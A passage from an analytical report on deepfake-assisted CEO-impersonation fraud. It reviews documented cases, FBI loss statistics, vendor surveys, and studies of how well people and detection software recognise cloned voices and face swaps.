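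No check inside the company stopped the first transfer. The finance director became suspicious when the scammers asked for more, and the bank and police then acted quickly enough to recover the money. If the scammers had stopped after the first half-million, the director might not have suspected fraud until the money was out of reach.

The police do not say whether the faces on the call were live or recorded, or how they established that the scammers had used deepfakes. They gave much better evidence in the 2026 case of the fake Singapore officials, where they obtained footage of the meeting and listed its faults. Most fraud cases probably have no such footage, because few people record a confidential meeting with their boss.

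### Ferrari and WPP

Companies have little reason to publicise failed attacks, so most of the known cases are thefts. The press reported two failed attempts in 2024.

Bloomberg reported in July that an executive at Ferrari had received WhatsApp messages from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The messages came from an unfamiliar number and mentioned a big acquisition and a non-disclosure agreement. The impostor then phoned, convincingly imitating Vigna's southern Italian accent, and said he was using another number because the matter was sensitive. The executive thought the voice sounded slightly mechanical and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days before, and the call ended abruptly.

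The voice was convincing enough for a live conversation, though a small flaw in it raised suspicion. The question about the book exposed the caller, and a better voice clone would not have helped the caller answer it. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari has not released a recording, so the evidence for a deepfake is weaker than in the Arup case.

The attempt on WPP, the advertising group, is better confirmed, because its chief executive, Mark Read, described it in an email to senior colleagues that the Guardian reported in May 2024. The criminals opened a WhatsApp account with a public photo of Read and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with the head of one of WPP's agencies. In the meeting they used a voice clone and YouTube footage of another executive, and impersonated Read off camera through the chat window. They asked the agency head to set up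 a new business, to try to get money and personal details.

WPP credited the vigilance of its staff, including the executive concerned, but did not say which detail exposed the fraud. Read's email warned colleagues about requests for passports or money and about secret deals. Most of the attack would have been possible without a deepfake. It resembles the fake meetings that the FBI described from 2019 to 2021, with a cloned voice and some existing video added.

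### The $129 million indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York made public an indictment of three men accused of taking part in a much larger scheme. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), police arrested two of them in Spain and one in the United Kingdom between June and September, and extradition requests are pending. Prosecutors allege that the scheme took in more than $129 million. No court has tested these allegations, and one defendant's lawyers told Kapko (2026), in *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*, that their client had no involvement.

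("Super intelligence" is the Justice Department's phrase and does not refer to some new kind of tool. The indictment itself just says artificial intelligence, as Brinsa, in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, points out.)

Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies between July 2024 and February 2026. It chose employees, usually in accounting, who could authorise large transfers. A typical target received an email through an electronic-signature service, apparently from the chief executive, with a non-disclosure agreement to sign. The criminals then made a phone or video call, using AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes the image, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The false boss sent the employee to a fake lawyer, who eventually gave the payment instructions.

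The lawyer made it look as if someone outside the company had vouched for the deal. The group generally used the names of real lawyers, often at one of the world's 50 largest firms, so an employee who looked up the name would find a match. One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script for these calls. According to Brinsa, if an employee asked whether any colleague had also signed the agreement, the lawyer was to say that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. An employee who then spoke to a colleague would have felt disloyal.

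The Justice Department listed six losses, from about $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. The other victims were hospital systems in Missouri and California, a mutual fund company in Massachusetts and a pet food company in Florida. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) puts their sum at about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total.

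Those six losses average $5.3 million, so about 24 thefts of that size would account for the whole $129 million. The real number may be higher, since prosecutors may have listed some of the larger losses, but even 50 thefts from 2,000 targeted companies would be a success rate of 2.5%. The group seems to have made its money by trying very many companies, most of which evidently did not pay.

On 8 October 2024 an employee of a New York investment firm received an email about a deal that the chief executive wanted help with. The employee authorised a payment of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment, according to *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026). Kapko counts this sum among the losses. Edelson's version is more likely to be right, because Brinsa also found it in the indictment and the Justice Department left the firm out of its list of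 losses. The indictment does not explain why the operations department stepped in. The payment might have broken a routine rule, or somebody might have thought it odd.

The cloned voices were probably live, since it would be hard to answer an employee's questions on a phone call with recordings. It is unknown whether the victims saw a live face swap. The Justice Department did not explain how the imitation worked, and the published accounts describe the use of AI across the whole scheme without distinguishing victims who saw a face from those who only heard a voice.

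The group does seem to have had a money-laundering specialist. Prosecutors say that one defendant, whose main role was laundering the proceeds, boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years, about three times what the scheme allegedly took. If the boast was true, he had other customers, and the best evidence in the case of a criminal service concerns money laundering rather than deepfakes.

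### Fideuram and the lawyer's voice

In February 2026, criminals persuaded Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo group, to send about €95 million abroad. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) recounts the fraud from a Milan court's seizure decree. On 23 February, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, the group's chief executive. The impostor said he wanted to buy a foreign bank quickly and secretly, with the money passing through Fideuram. Molesini noticed the number was not the one he knew, but the familiar tone convinced him.

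A man then contacted Molesini, posing as Paolo Nastasi, a real partner at the law firm A&O Shearman. Molesini knew Nastasi and recognised his voice on the phone, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), which follows a report in Corriere della Sera. The impostor had him sign a confidentiality agreement and sent him a power of attorney and eleven payment instructions on the firm's headed paper.

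The criminals also needed the help of Fideuram's head of finance, so they sent him a WhatsApp message posing as the bank's chief executive. It told him that Molesini would be in touch about urgent, confidential transfers. When Molesini called, each man seemed to confirm what the other had heard. Requiring two people to take part in a payment gives little protection if criminals can deceive them separately.

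The first transfer, of €4.98 million, went to Portugal on the day of the first message. Six more went to Portuguese companies on 24 February, and on 25 February four payments totalling €42.6 million went to one company's account in Hong Kong. That day the Portuguese bank BPI told Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious. Il Giornale credits Fideuram's internal checks with raising the alarm, and the two versions could both be true if BPI's warning prompted those checks.

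Fideuram recovered the €42.6 million from Hong Kong, and €13.1 million remained frozen in Portugal, leaving about €39.5 million missing. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports €53 million recovered and €36 million missing. Those amounts add up to several million less than the €95 million stolen, so the decree's figures are probably more accurate.

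The evidence for a deepfake is much weaker than the evidence for the theft. Reuters attributes the claim about the cloned voice to two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment. Molesini believed he recognised the voice, which is consistent with a clone, but a good human mimic might also have fooled him. The criminals imitated both bosses in writing, and the cloned voice, if the sources are right, was the lawyer's.

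Criminals had already cloned the voice of an Italian government minister in 2025, according to Reuters, and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million, which the authorities later recovered. That was not a fake-boss scam, since Moratti did not work for the minister. Il Giornale also lists older frauds against Italian companies, including €18 million taken from the engineering group Maire Tecnimont, and treats the cloned voice at Fideuram as the new element. Criminals could evidently steal very large sums from companies before they had voice cloning.

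### A $36 million call with no reported deepfake

Another large theft could easily be mistaken for a deepfake attack. On 9 April 2026 the chief executive of a company in Singapore received a WhatsApp call from a man posing as the chairman of the firm's headquarters, who put him in charge of an acquisition. The chief executive told his finance chief to arrange the money. Between 13 and 17 April they sent US$36.3 million to two local bank accounts, most of it from a subsidiary in Luxembourg. The chief executive discovered the fraud when he checked with the real chairman.

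The Singapore Police Force (2026) classed the theft as business email compromise. Fintech News Singapore described it alongside the fake meeting with the prime minister and wrote that scammers increasingly combine AI with older tricks, but it did not report a deepfake in this case either. The caller may have used a voice clone. He may also have relied on a poor line or on the chief executive not knowing the chairman's voice well. Without more evidence, the theft counts as a fake-boss scam but not as a deepfake case.

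The authorities seized US$9.7 million in Singapore and froze over US$11.1 million in Hong Kong, together about 57% of the total. They also arrested two people suspected of helping to open an account for the money.

The same article describes a fraud from that month that used email rather than voice. Criminals swapped two letters in a supplier's email domain and got US$6.6 million from a commodity trading firm. The firm discovered the fraud the next day, and banks and police recovered all the money.

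### The attacks compared

The table first lists the attacks that officials or companies have confirmed, then the one alleged in the American indictment, the two that depend on unnamed sources, and the Singapore call.

| Attack | Who says it was a deepfake | Voice or video | Live or recorded | Sum sent | Recovered or frozen | Check that worked or failed | Evidence of a bought service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
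| Arup, 2024 | Police and company | Both | Recorded | US$25.6m | None reported | Contact with head office, too late | None |
| WPP, 2024 | Company | Cloned voice, with YouTube footage | Voice not stated; footage recorded | Nothing | Not needed | Staff suspicion, cause not given | None |
| Singapore, March 2025 | Police | Video meeting | Not stated | US$499,000 | All | Second request raised suspicion after the first payment | None |
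| US indictment, 2024–26 | Prosecutors, not yet proved | Voice, sometimes video | Voice probably live | Over $129m | Not stated | Back office stopped one payment of $2.85m | None |
| Ferrari, 2024 | Unnamed sources | Voice | Live | Nothing | Not needed | Question about a book | None |
| Fideuram, 2026 | Unnamed sources | Lawyer's voice | Probably live | €95.2m | €55.7m | Bank checks, after eleven payments | None |
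| Singapore, April 2026 | Nobody | Phone call | Live | US$36.3m | US$20.8m | Call to the real chairman, too late | None |

The amount recovered depended heavily on how soon the alarm followed the payment. In the 2025 Singapore case, the victim raised the alarm the day after paying and lost nothing. Most of the money Fideuram recovered had been sent on the day of the alert. Much of what had gone to Portugal earlier had already disappeared.

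In most of these cases, the target did not expose the fraud by noticing a flaw in the fake. At Ferrari, a mechanical tone helped. In the other cases where the decisive step has been described, someone spoke to the real head office or chairman, a back office held a payment, a bank found a payment suspicious, or the scammers raised suspicion by making a further request.

### Where the tools came from

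The last column is empty because nobody has published evidence that the attackers in any of these cases bought or rented a deepfake from a criminal seller. NordStellar's forecast depends on a link between such attacks and those sellers.

A lack of investigation probably explains much of the gap. Ferrari and WPP had no stolen money to trace, and the police had no suspect's computer to examine when they described the Arup case. The Singapore police wrote mainly about how they had recovered the money and how other companies could protect themselves. Bot Mutiny noted that the Justice Department did not name any of the tools, even with three men under arrest. The department may know more than it has made public, but prosecutors can prove a fraud without showing where the fraudster got the software.

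The empty column is only weak evidence that the criminals didn't rent their deepfakes. A rough calculation can assume that investigators discover and publish one rental in ten. If the criminals had rented in all six cases where somebody reports a deepfake, there would still be a 53% chance of finding no evidence in any of them. If they had rented in none, the chance would be 100%. An empty column is therefore less than twice as likely if they rented in none of the cases as if they rented in all six. The evidence is even weaker if the same gang was behind several of the attacks.

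A better reason to doubt that these criminals relied on the deepfake trade is that their attacks needed so little of what it sells. The Arup gang needed finished clips. The criminals used public footage and a cloned voice at WPP, and only a voice at Ferrari and Fideuram. A capable gang could get all of that without a criminal seller. Criminals are most likely to need a seller for live face swapping, which may have been used in the 2025 Singapore meeting or some of the American calls, but no one has said that it was.

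Most of the attacks also came before the rise in posts. NordStellar compared the first five months of 2026 with 2025. Of the attacks with a reported deepfake, only the Fideuram attack and the end of the American scheme fall within those five months. The group in the American indictment had allegedly been at work for a year and a half by January 2026. Several gangs had therefore obtained usable deepfakes while the posts averaged about 55 a month or fewer, assuming that 2024 was no busier than 2025.

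This does not rule out newer, less skilled buyers. The attacks on record are mostly multimillion-dollar thefts from large organisations, by people who could research a company, impersonate a lawyer convincingly and move the money through several countries. A beginner with a rented voice clone would be more likely to try to steal a few thousand dollars from a small firm, and the police and the press would have little reason to write about it.

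## How much fake-boss fraud involves deepfakes

A few publicised thefts can't show how often criminals use deepfakes in ordinary cases. The FBI's complaint figures cover far more victims and put AI-related cases at about 1% of losses from business email compromise (BEC) in 2025. Deepfakes appear much more common in company surveys. In one, about four in ten security chiefs reported a deepfake on a staff phone call within the past year. Neither source measures the share of fake-boss fraud that involves a deepfake, and much of the gap between them exists because they count different things.

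### BEC losses from 2023 to 2025

NordStellar supported its warning by citing an 11% rise in losses from business email compromise (BEC) in 2025. The FBI's figures show a 10.0% rise, most of which reversed a fall in 2024. Losses grew by 3.4% from 2023 to 2025, less than US inflation over the same period.

| BEC reports to the FBI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
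| Complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Average loss per complaint | $137,000 | $129,000 | $123,000 |
| Losses reported by people aged 60 or over | $382 million | $385 million | $568 million |
| Losses reported by everyone else | $2.56 billion | $2.39 billion | $2.48 billion |

Complaints rose by 15.5% in 2025, but the average loss fell for the second year running. If deepfakes were mainly helping criminals steal larger sums, the average should have gone up. But a falling average would be consistent with a version of NordStellar's argument in which cheap tools bring in beginners who steal small amounts.

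People aged 60 or over accounted for about two thirds of the rise in losses in 2025. The FBI notes that some of them may have been reporting for a business. But its BEC category also includes private victims, such as the elderly house buyer in Missouri, and older people are probably more common among those victims than in finance departments. Everyone else reported losses about 3% lower in 2025 than in 2023. The rise NordStellar cites may therefore have little to do with fake bosses.

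BEC is still the second-costliest crime on the list published by IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, but losses from other frauds are growing much faster. Between 2024 and 2025, losses rose by 32% for investment fraud and 38% for romance fraud, and they nearly doubled for scams in which criminals pose as government officials. These figures are weak evidence that deepfake sellers mostly serve romance and investment scammers. They roughly fit that pattern, but investment losses had also grown by 44% the year before, and criminals have many ways to run these scams without a deepfake.

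### What the AI label covers

The FBI published AI-related complaints as a separate category for the first time in April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. It received 22,364 of them in 2025, with losses of $893 million. The shares in the table are the AI-related figures divided by the FBI's totals for each crime.

| Crime | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints | AI-related losses | Share of losses |
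|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| BEC | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Posing as government | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| All crimes | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

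A BEC complaint was about a quarter as likely as the average complaint to carry the AI label. Fraudsters who target companies may use AI less than other fraudsters do, or their victims may only notice it less, and the figures can't show which.

The FBI defines an AI-related complaint as one whose reported information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The definition does not require a deepfake. Whether a complaint qualifies depends mostly on whether the victim mentions AI, though FBI analysts also review complaints and add labels. A finance clerk who received an email written by a chatbot could be among the 135, and the FBI gives such emails as its first example of AI in BEC. An investor who lost money on a fake trading program that promised to pick shares with AI would also seem to qualify. U.S. Bank's page for customers wrongly describes all 22,000 complaints as scams involving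 "AI-generated voice or video".

The AI-related BEC cases cost $224,000 each on average, compared with $122,000 for the rest. The difference could mean that criminals keep deepfakes for bigger targets, but there were only 135 AI-related cases, so a single $10 million theft would have added about $74,000 to their average. Victims of large thefts are also more likely to have an investigator tell them how the criminals did it.

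The AI-related losses that the FBI lists by type of crime add up to $799 million, about $95 million short of the total, and 8,868 of the complaints are also missing from the breakdown. The report's notes don't explain the difference. If all the missing losses came from BEC, the AI-related share of BEC losses would be 4.1% instead of 1%.

The FBI thinks its AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. In its annual report, the FBI notes that only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud was AI-related, and takes the gap as proof that victims often fail to notice AI. The gap doesn't prove this, because the same gap would also appear if most investment scammers hadn't used AI and victims had recognised it whenever it was used.

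The American indictment made public in November 2026 is a better reason to suspect an undercount. If the scheme took its alleged $129 million at an even pace over 20 months, it took about $77 million in 2025. That is about two and a half times the $30.3 million in AI-related BEC losses that the FBI recorded for all criminals that year. Victims who overlooked the AI may account for only part of the difference, because some of the group's victims were outside the United States and others may have gone to the police without filing an online complaint. The allegations are unproved, but if they are even roughly right, $30.3 million is unlikely to be close to the full amount.

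### If victims recognised one case in ten

The FBI's $3.05 billion BEC total already includes money lost by victims who never suspected AI. Correcting for them increases the losses labelled as AI-related but not the total, so the corrected AI share is the recorded share divided by the fraction of AI cases that victims recognised.

| AI cases that victims recognised | AI-related BEC losses | Share of all BEC losses |
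|---|---|---|
| All | $30 million | 1% |
| One in two | $61 million | 2% |
| One in five | $151 million | 5% |
| One in ten | $303 million | 10% |
| One in fifty | $1.5 billion | 50% |

If victims recognised one in ten of the cases that involved AI, then AI played some part in about 10% of business email compromise (BEC) losses. For that share to reach half, victims would have to miss 49 out of 50 such cases.

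The calculation assumes that unrecognised cases cost as much as recognised ones. If unrecognised cases cost only as much as ordinary BEC cases, the total at one in ten would be about $179 million, or 6%.

One in ten also seems a low rate for deepfakes in particular. Someone who receives a well-written email has no reason to think a chatbot wrote it and may never find out. But someone who took orders from the boss on a video call, then learns that the boss was never there, knows that the criminals faked the face somehow. Voices are harder to judge because the caller could have been a good mimic. Victims probably overlook AI-written text far more often than deepfakes, so a large correction would mostly add emails.

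The 1% figure shouldn't be quoted as the share of fake-boss fraud that uses deepfakes, because BEC also includes false supplier invoices and hijacked house purchases. The FBI doesn't publish a separate total for fake bosses. Suppose they account for a fifth of BEC losses, or about $609 million, and that half of the AI-related BEC losses involved a deepfaked boss. Deepfakes would then account for 2.5% of fake-boss losses as recorded, or 25% if victims recognised only one case in ten. Both assumptions are guesses, and the result also depends heavily on how many deepfakes victims recognise.

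Many victims never report fraud, but this may have little effect on AI's measured share of losses. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives the Consumer Federation of America's estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025 and $6.3 billion to fraud involving AI. Both figures are about seven times the losses reported to the FBI, so the federation seems to have scaled them up by the same factor, which leaves AI's share at 4.3%. Unreported crime changes that share only if victims of deepfakes are more or less likely to report than other victims. A company that obeyed a fake chief executive might well be more embarrassed than one that paid a false invoice, but nobody has measured this.

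### Gartner's survey of security chiefs

Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed 297 senior cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2026. *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in the previous 12 months, 41% had at least one incident in which someone used a deepfake on an audio call with an employee, and 36% had one on a video call.

Gartner found that about 122 of the 297 organisations in its sample (41%) had received a deepfake phone call. That is almost as many as the 135 AI-related BEC complaints the FBI received in a year.

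Failed attempts help reconcile the two figures. In *Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call*, Hinton (2026) points out that Gartner counted attempts that staff caught as well as those that worked, so the 41% measures exposure rather than loss. (Hinton's opening is less precise and puts the security chiefs themselves on the calls.) Companies can report a failed attempt to the FBI, but few have much reason to. Gartner's survey a year earlier suggests how large the gap between exposure and loss could be. According to Çelebi (2025), 44% of companies in that survey had a deepfake audio incident, and apparently only about 6% of those incidents did damage. (The headline of Çelebi's article, *Sophos*, credits the survey to the security company of that name.) If the 6% also holds for the companies that had incidents, fewer than 3% of all those surveyed suffered damage from a deepfake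 call.

Gartner's question also covered much more than fake bosses asking the finance department for payments. A caller who used a cloned voice to ask the IT help desk for a new password would count, and so might an applicant who used a false face in a remote job interview.

It is also unclear how respondents knew a caller was a deepfake. A security chief usually hears about a suspicious call from the employee who took it, often with no recording to examine. Jessica Barker, who runs a security consultancy, says criminals use voice clones more often than deepfake video, which they mostly keep for high-value targets (Page (2026), in *Deepfakes attacks on the rise*). If so, it is odd that Gartner's figure for video is only five points below its figure for audio. Perhaps job interviews account for many of the video incidents, or some employees mistook a bad connection for a deepfake.

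Older methods remain more common in Gartner's results. Phishing emails or business email compromise had reached 79% of the organisations, and fraudulent calls or texts had reached 58%. Hinton reports that Gartner analyst Craig Porter expects most attacks to keep relying on things like stolen passwords and weak account-recovery procedures. Gartner sells advice to security departments, so a more alarming message would be unlikely to hurt its business.

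### The million-dollar losses in Pindrop's survey

Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting fake voices, published a survey of over 250 American security leaders in September 2026. In it, 74% said they had faced a suspected deepfake attack in the previous 12 months. Of those, nearly half put the cost at $500,000 or more, and a quarter put it above $1 million (Palmer, 2026, *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns*).

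Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one* that these costs include repairs and staff time as well as direct losses. Forty-nine per cent of the affected organisations also reported a further cyberattack, such as ransomware. If a criminal used a cloned voice to get a password and then locked the company's files, the survey could include the whole clean-up in the cost of a deepfake, even though the attack was not a fake-boss payment fraud.

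The 74% also combines attacks that respondents experienced with attacks they only suspected. Unlike the FBI's complainants, many respondents may not have had a theft that prompted them to investigate.

By a rough calculation, Pindrop's numbers are far higher than the FBI's. In a sample of 250, 74% is 185 organisations. If a quarter of those had costs of at least $1 million and another quarter, or slightly fewer, had costs of at least $500,000, their costs total at least $68 million, more than twice the AI-related BEC losses that the FBI recorded nationwide in 2025. If 10,000 American companies had costs at the same rate as Pindrop's sample, the total would be at least $2.7 billion, close to the FBI's total for all BEC, with or without AI.

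The difference could mean that companies almost never report these attacks, but it seems more likely that most of it arises because Pindrop measures something much wider than theft by a fake boss, and does so at companies that aren't typical. People who have just dealt with a suspected deepfake are more likely to answer a questionnaire about deepfakes, and large companies face more attackers and higher costs.

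Surveys by other companies that sell protection are also hard to reconcile. In the *2025 Fall Threat Report* (2025) from IRONSCALES, an email-security company, 85% of respondents had a deepfake-related incident within a year and 55% lost money. Just over 5% lost $1 million or more. In Pindrop's survey, the million-dollar group works out at more than 18% of all respondents, although that figure includes costs besides lost money. IRONSCALES puts the average loss at over $280,000, not far above the FBI's $224,000 for AI-related BEC, but the two sources differ enormously on how many companies suffer a successful attack.

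Trustpair, which sells software to prevent payment fraud, found that 71% of American companies had seen more AI-powered fraud attempts in the past year, according to CIO Dive. One in four reported a six-figure loss "due to fraud", but that fraud didn't necessarily involve AI.

### Police elsewhere, and insurers

Foreign victims in more than 200 countries filed complaints with the FBI in 2025, reporting losses of almost $1.6 billion. People in the United Kingdom filed 4,106 complaints, and people in India filed 5,879. These are too few to measure fraud in either country, because most victims there would go to their own police or bank.

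Police figures from Asia have the same problems as the FBI's. The roughly 300 face-swap frauds that Chinese police had solved by September 2026 put about $71 million at risk, more than twice the FBI's figure for AI-related BEC. But that total includes frauds that didn't involve fake bosses, and it leaves out unsolved cases and presumably scams that used only a voice. If the caller in Singapore's $36.3 million phone fraud did use a voice clone, a count of deepfake cases would miss one of the largest fake-boss thefts on record.

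Even a complete set of insurance claims might not show how often deepfakes are involved. Insurers investigate claims before they pay them, but their disputes with customers tend to be about other facts. Hinton describes the usual problem as a finance clerk who approves a payment after a convincing call, which leaves the insurer and customer to argue over whether the policy covers a transfer that an employee authorised. A court recently decided such a dispute over a $475,000 wire. An insurer can check whether the company had a written call-back procedure, but it has much less need to establish whether the voice on the phone was machine-generated.

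### Figures that overlap with the rise in posts

The FBI's data stop before the 2026 rise in posts, so the 1% figure can serve only as a baseline. There are no AI-related figures for 2024 to show how fast the number was already growing. Publicity could also raise the figure, because an employee who has read about deepfake bosses is more likely to mention AI in a complaint, whether or not the criminals used it.

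Gartner's survey does overlap with the rise, and Gartner asked similar questions a year earlier. Gartner's *Why CIOs Can't Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) gives the earlier results: 43% of 302 security leaders reported a deepfake audio incident and 37% a video one. The 2026 figures are slightly lower, at 41% and 36%. Chance could easily produce such small changes in samples this small, so attacks may have risen a little, fallen a little or stayed level.

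(A hasty comparison would find a collapse. Gartner (2025) also published a figure of 62%, and setting that beside 2026's 41% would suggest that a third of the problem had gone away. The 62% covered any deepfake attack that involved deceiving people or exploiting automated processes, while the 41% covers only audio calls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses* rounded the 62% up for its headline.)

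Three or four of the 12 months that Gartner asked about in 2026 fell after the start of January. On the simple assumption that criminals chose companies at random, a tripling of deepfake calls in those months, matching that in posts, should have raised the share of companies with at least one audio incident from 43% to about 60%, but the share didn't rise.

This is some evidence, from the right months, that attacks did not rise in step with posts, but it isn't conclusive. Gartner asked whether a company had any incident, not how many, so a company that went from one deepfake call a year to ten would look the same in both surveys. If criminals mostly return to the same large targets, attacks could have tripled without adding many new victims. If buyers need a year or more to turn a new tool into a working fraud, as the delays between communities on the Dread forum might suggest, spring 2026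 was too early to see the effect.

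## Whether staff, software and payment checks stop a faked boss

A bigger supply of deepfakes matters less to a company if a convincing fake isn't enough to get a payment made. An employee might recognise the fake, software might flag it, or a payment rule might stop the transfer even if everyone is fooled. Experiments give little reason to rely on employees to spot fakes, and detection software often does much worse on new material than on the tests it was built for. Payment rules offer the best protection because they work even against a perfect fake, as long as staff follow them.

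### How well people recognise a fake

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, 2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. In one of their two tests, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they judged the speaker to be the same about 80% of the time. They typically made that mistake with only 11% of pairs of real people who sounded alike, so they weren't simply answering yes to every pair.

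In the other test, 300 listeners knew that some clips came from AI. They recognised 61% of the clones but also mistook about a third of the real voices for fakes.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. Players recognised 71% of the fakes overall, but only 61% of those from commercial services. The game presented difficult fakes more often than easy ones, so 71% is probably a little low. Players accepted only 64% of the genuine recordings, compared with 73% in a similar study in 2021. Müller and Choong interpret this as growing distrust of real speech, though the two studies used different recordings. An employee who judged calls as these players did would suspect the real boss more than a third of the time.

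Face swaps are at least as hard to spot. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 1,901 people ten-second videos, half of them face swaps, and the viewers caught 50% of the fakes. The videos came from an older research collection, so current software may be more convincing. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested about 118 student volunteers with silent five-second clips. The students caught 69% of the swaps made with FaceFusion but only 43% of those made with InSwapper, although the second figure is based on just 46 answers. InSwapper comes from InsightFace, the company whose face-swapping model was found in Haotian's software.

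The volunteers also judged videos that AI had generated from scratch, which a criminal could play into a meeting as a recording. They caught 53% of these, but only 25% of those from one generator. They wrongly called about the same share of real videos fake, so they apparently couldn't tell that generator's clips from real ones.

| Experiment | Material | People | Fakes recognised | Genuine clips recognised |
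|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Voice clones | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Müller and Choong | Artificial voices from 138 systems | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Face-swap videos | 1,901 | 50% | 75% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Fully generated videos, no sound | about 118 | 53% | 76% |

An employee on a real call in some ways has a harder task than the volunteers in the table. The volunteers knew they were looking for fakes, about half of what they saw or heard was fake, and many could replay a clip before answering. An employee hears the boss once, expects the call to be genuine, and is busy working out how to carry out the request. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) argues that people are likely to do worse under time pressure and strong emotion, which is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

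*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real conditions by using the opening lines of scam calls, some of them urgent. Listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. But the study had only 22 listeners and four voices, and the artificial voices didn't imitate anyone, so the result is weak evidence of how well staff would spot a cloned boss.

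Employees also have advantages the volunteers lacked. The experiments used strangers' voices, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that people who know a speaker well may be harder to fool. That would help an executive's assistant more than a regional clerk who has heard the chief executive only in company videos. An employee can also ask a question the criminal can't answer, as the Ferrari executive did.

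### Whether training helps

Practice makes people slightly better at spotting fakes. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had 110 people judge videos, told them the answer after each one, and then showed them the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on one set and from 60% to 68% on another. These gains are small given that participants had already heard the answers, and they would probably have been smaller with new videos. Participants also overestimated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

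*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested workplace training against phishing emails rather than calls. The study followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system through eight months of simulated attacks. Employees who clicked on a bad link saw a training page or, in the control group, an error message. Training cut the average failure rate by only 2%. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, which suggests that many employees barely read the page.

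In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) randomly assigned 12,511 employees of a financial technology company to videos and a quiz, the same with interactive exercises, or no training. Neither kind of training significantly affected how many people clicked on or reported the phishing email. How convincing the email was mattered more, with 7% of employees clicking on the easiest emails to spot and 15% on the hardest. If the same is true of calls, the quality of a voice clone will matter more than whether employees have watched an annual training video.

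Rozema and Davis did find that in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group they examined, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked on it, which would give a security team time to warn other staff. A fake-boss scam mostly removes that protection, because the criminal contacts only one or two people and tells them to keep it secret.

Neither trial tested whether staff can learn a simple payment rule, such as ringing the number in the directory before paying. Recognising a fake takes judgement, and the signs change as the tools improve, but the rule stays the same. Training in that rule might work much better, but these results can't confirm it.

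### What detection software looks for

Detection software looks for traces left by the faking process. Early video detectors checked for odd blinking, facial features slightly out of place, or a face whose colour didn't match its surroundings, according to *Detecting anti-forensic deepfakes with identity-aware multi-branch networks*. Newer ones learn what to look for from large collections of real and fake videos. They may pick up statistical patterns too fine for people to see, changes from frame to frame, or lips that don't match the sound. Voice detectors look for similar irregularities in how the frequencies in speech change over time.

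A detector trained on one set of fakes may miss the traces left by a different tool. Shykula and colleagues tested nine video detectors, all trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so 50% is no better than guessing. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on a familiar kind of test, made up of face swaps and animated faces, but only between 44% and 70% on the new, fully generated videos.

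Some of that drop is avoidable. When the researchers retrained the best detector on videos from one of the new generators, it scored at least 93% on three commercial generators that were not in its training data. But retraining on a second generator barely helped, and retraining on a third lowered the average score. A company buying a detector can't easily tell which of these results it will get with next year's face-swap software.

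Detectors also do worse on deepfakes collected from the internet. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a test on material shared on social media during 2024. Freely available detectors lost about half their score, and no commercial product reached 90% accuracy. Social media posts differ from calls to finance departments, but they are closer to what criminals use than a laboratory collection is.

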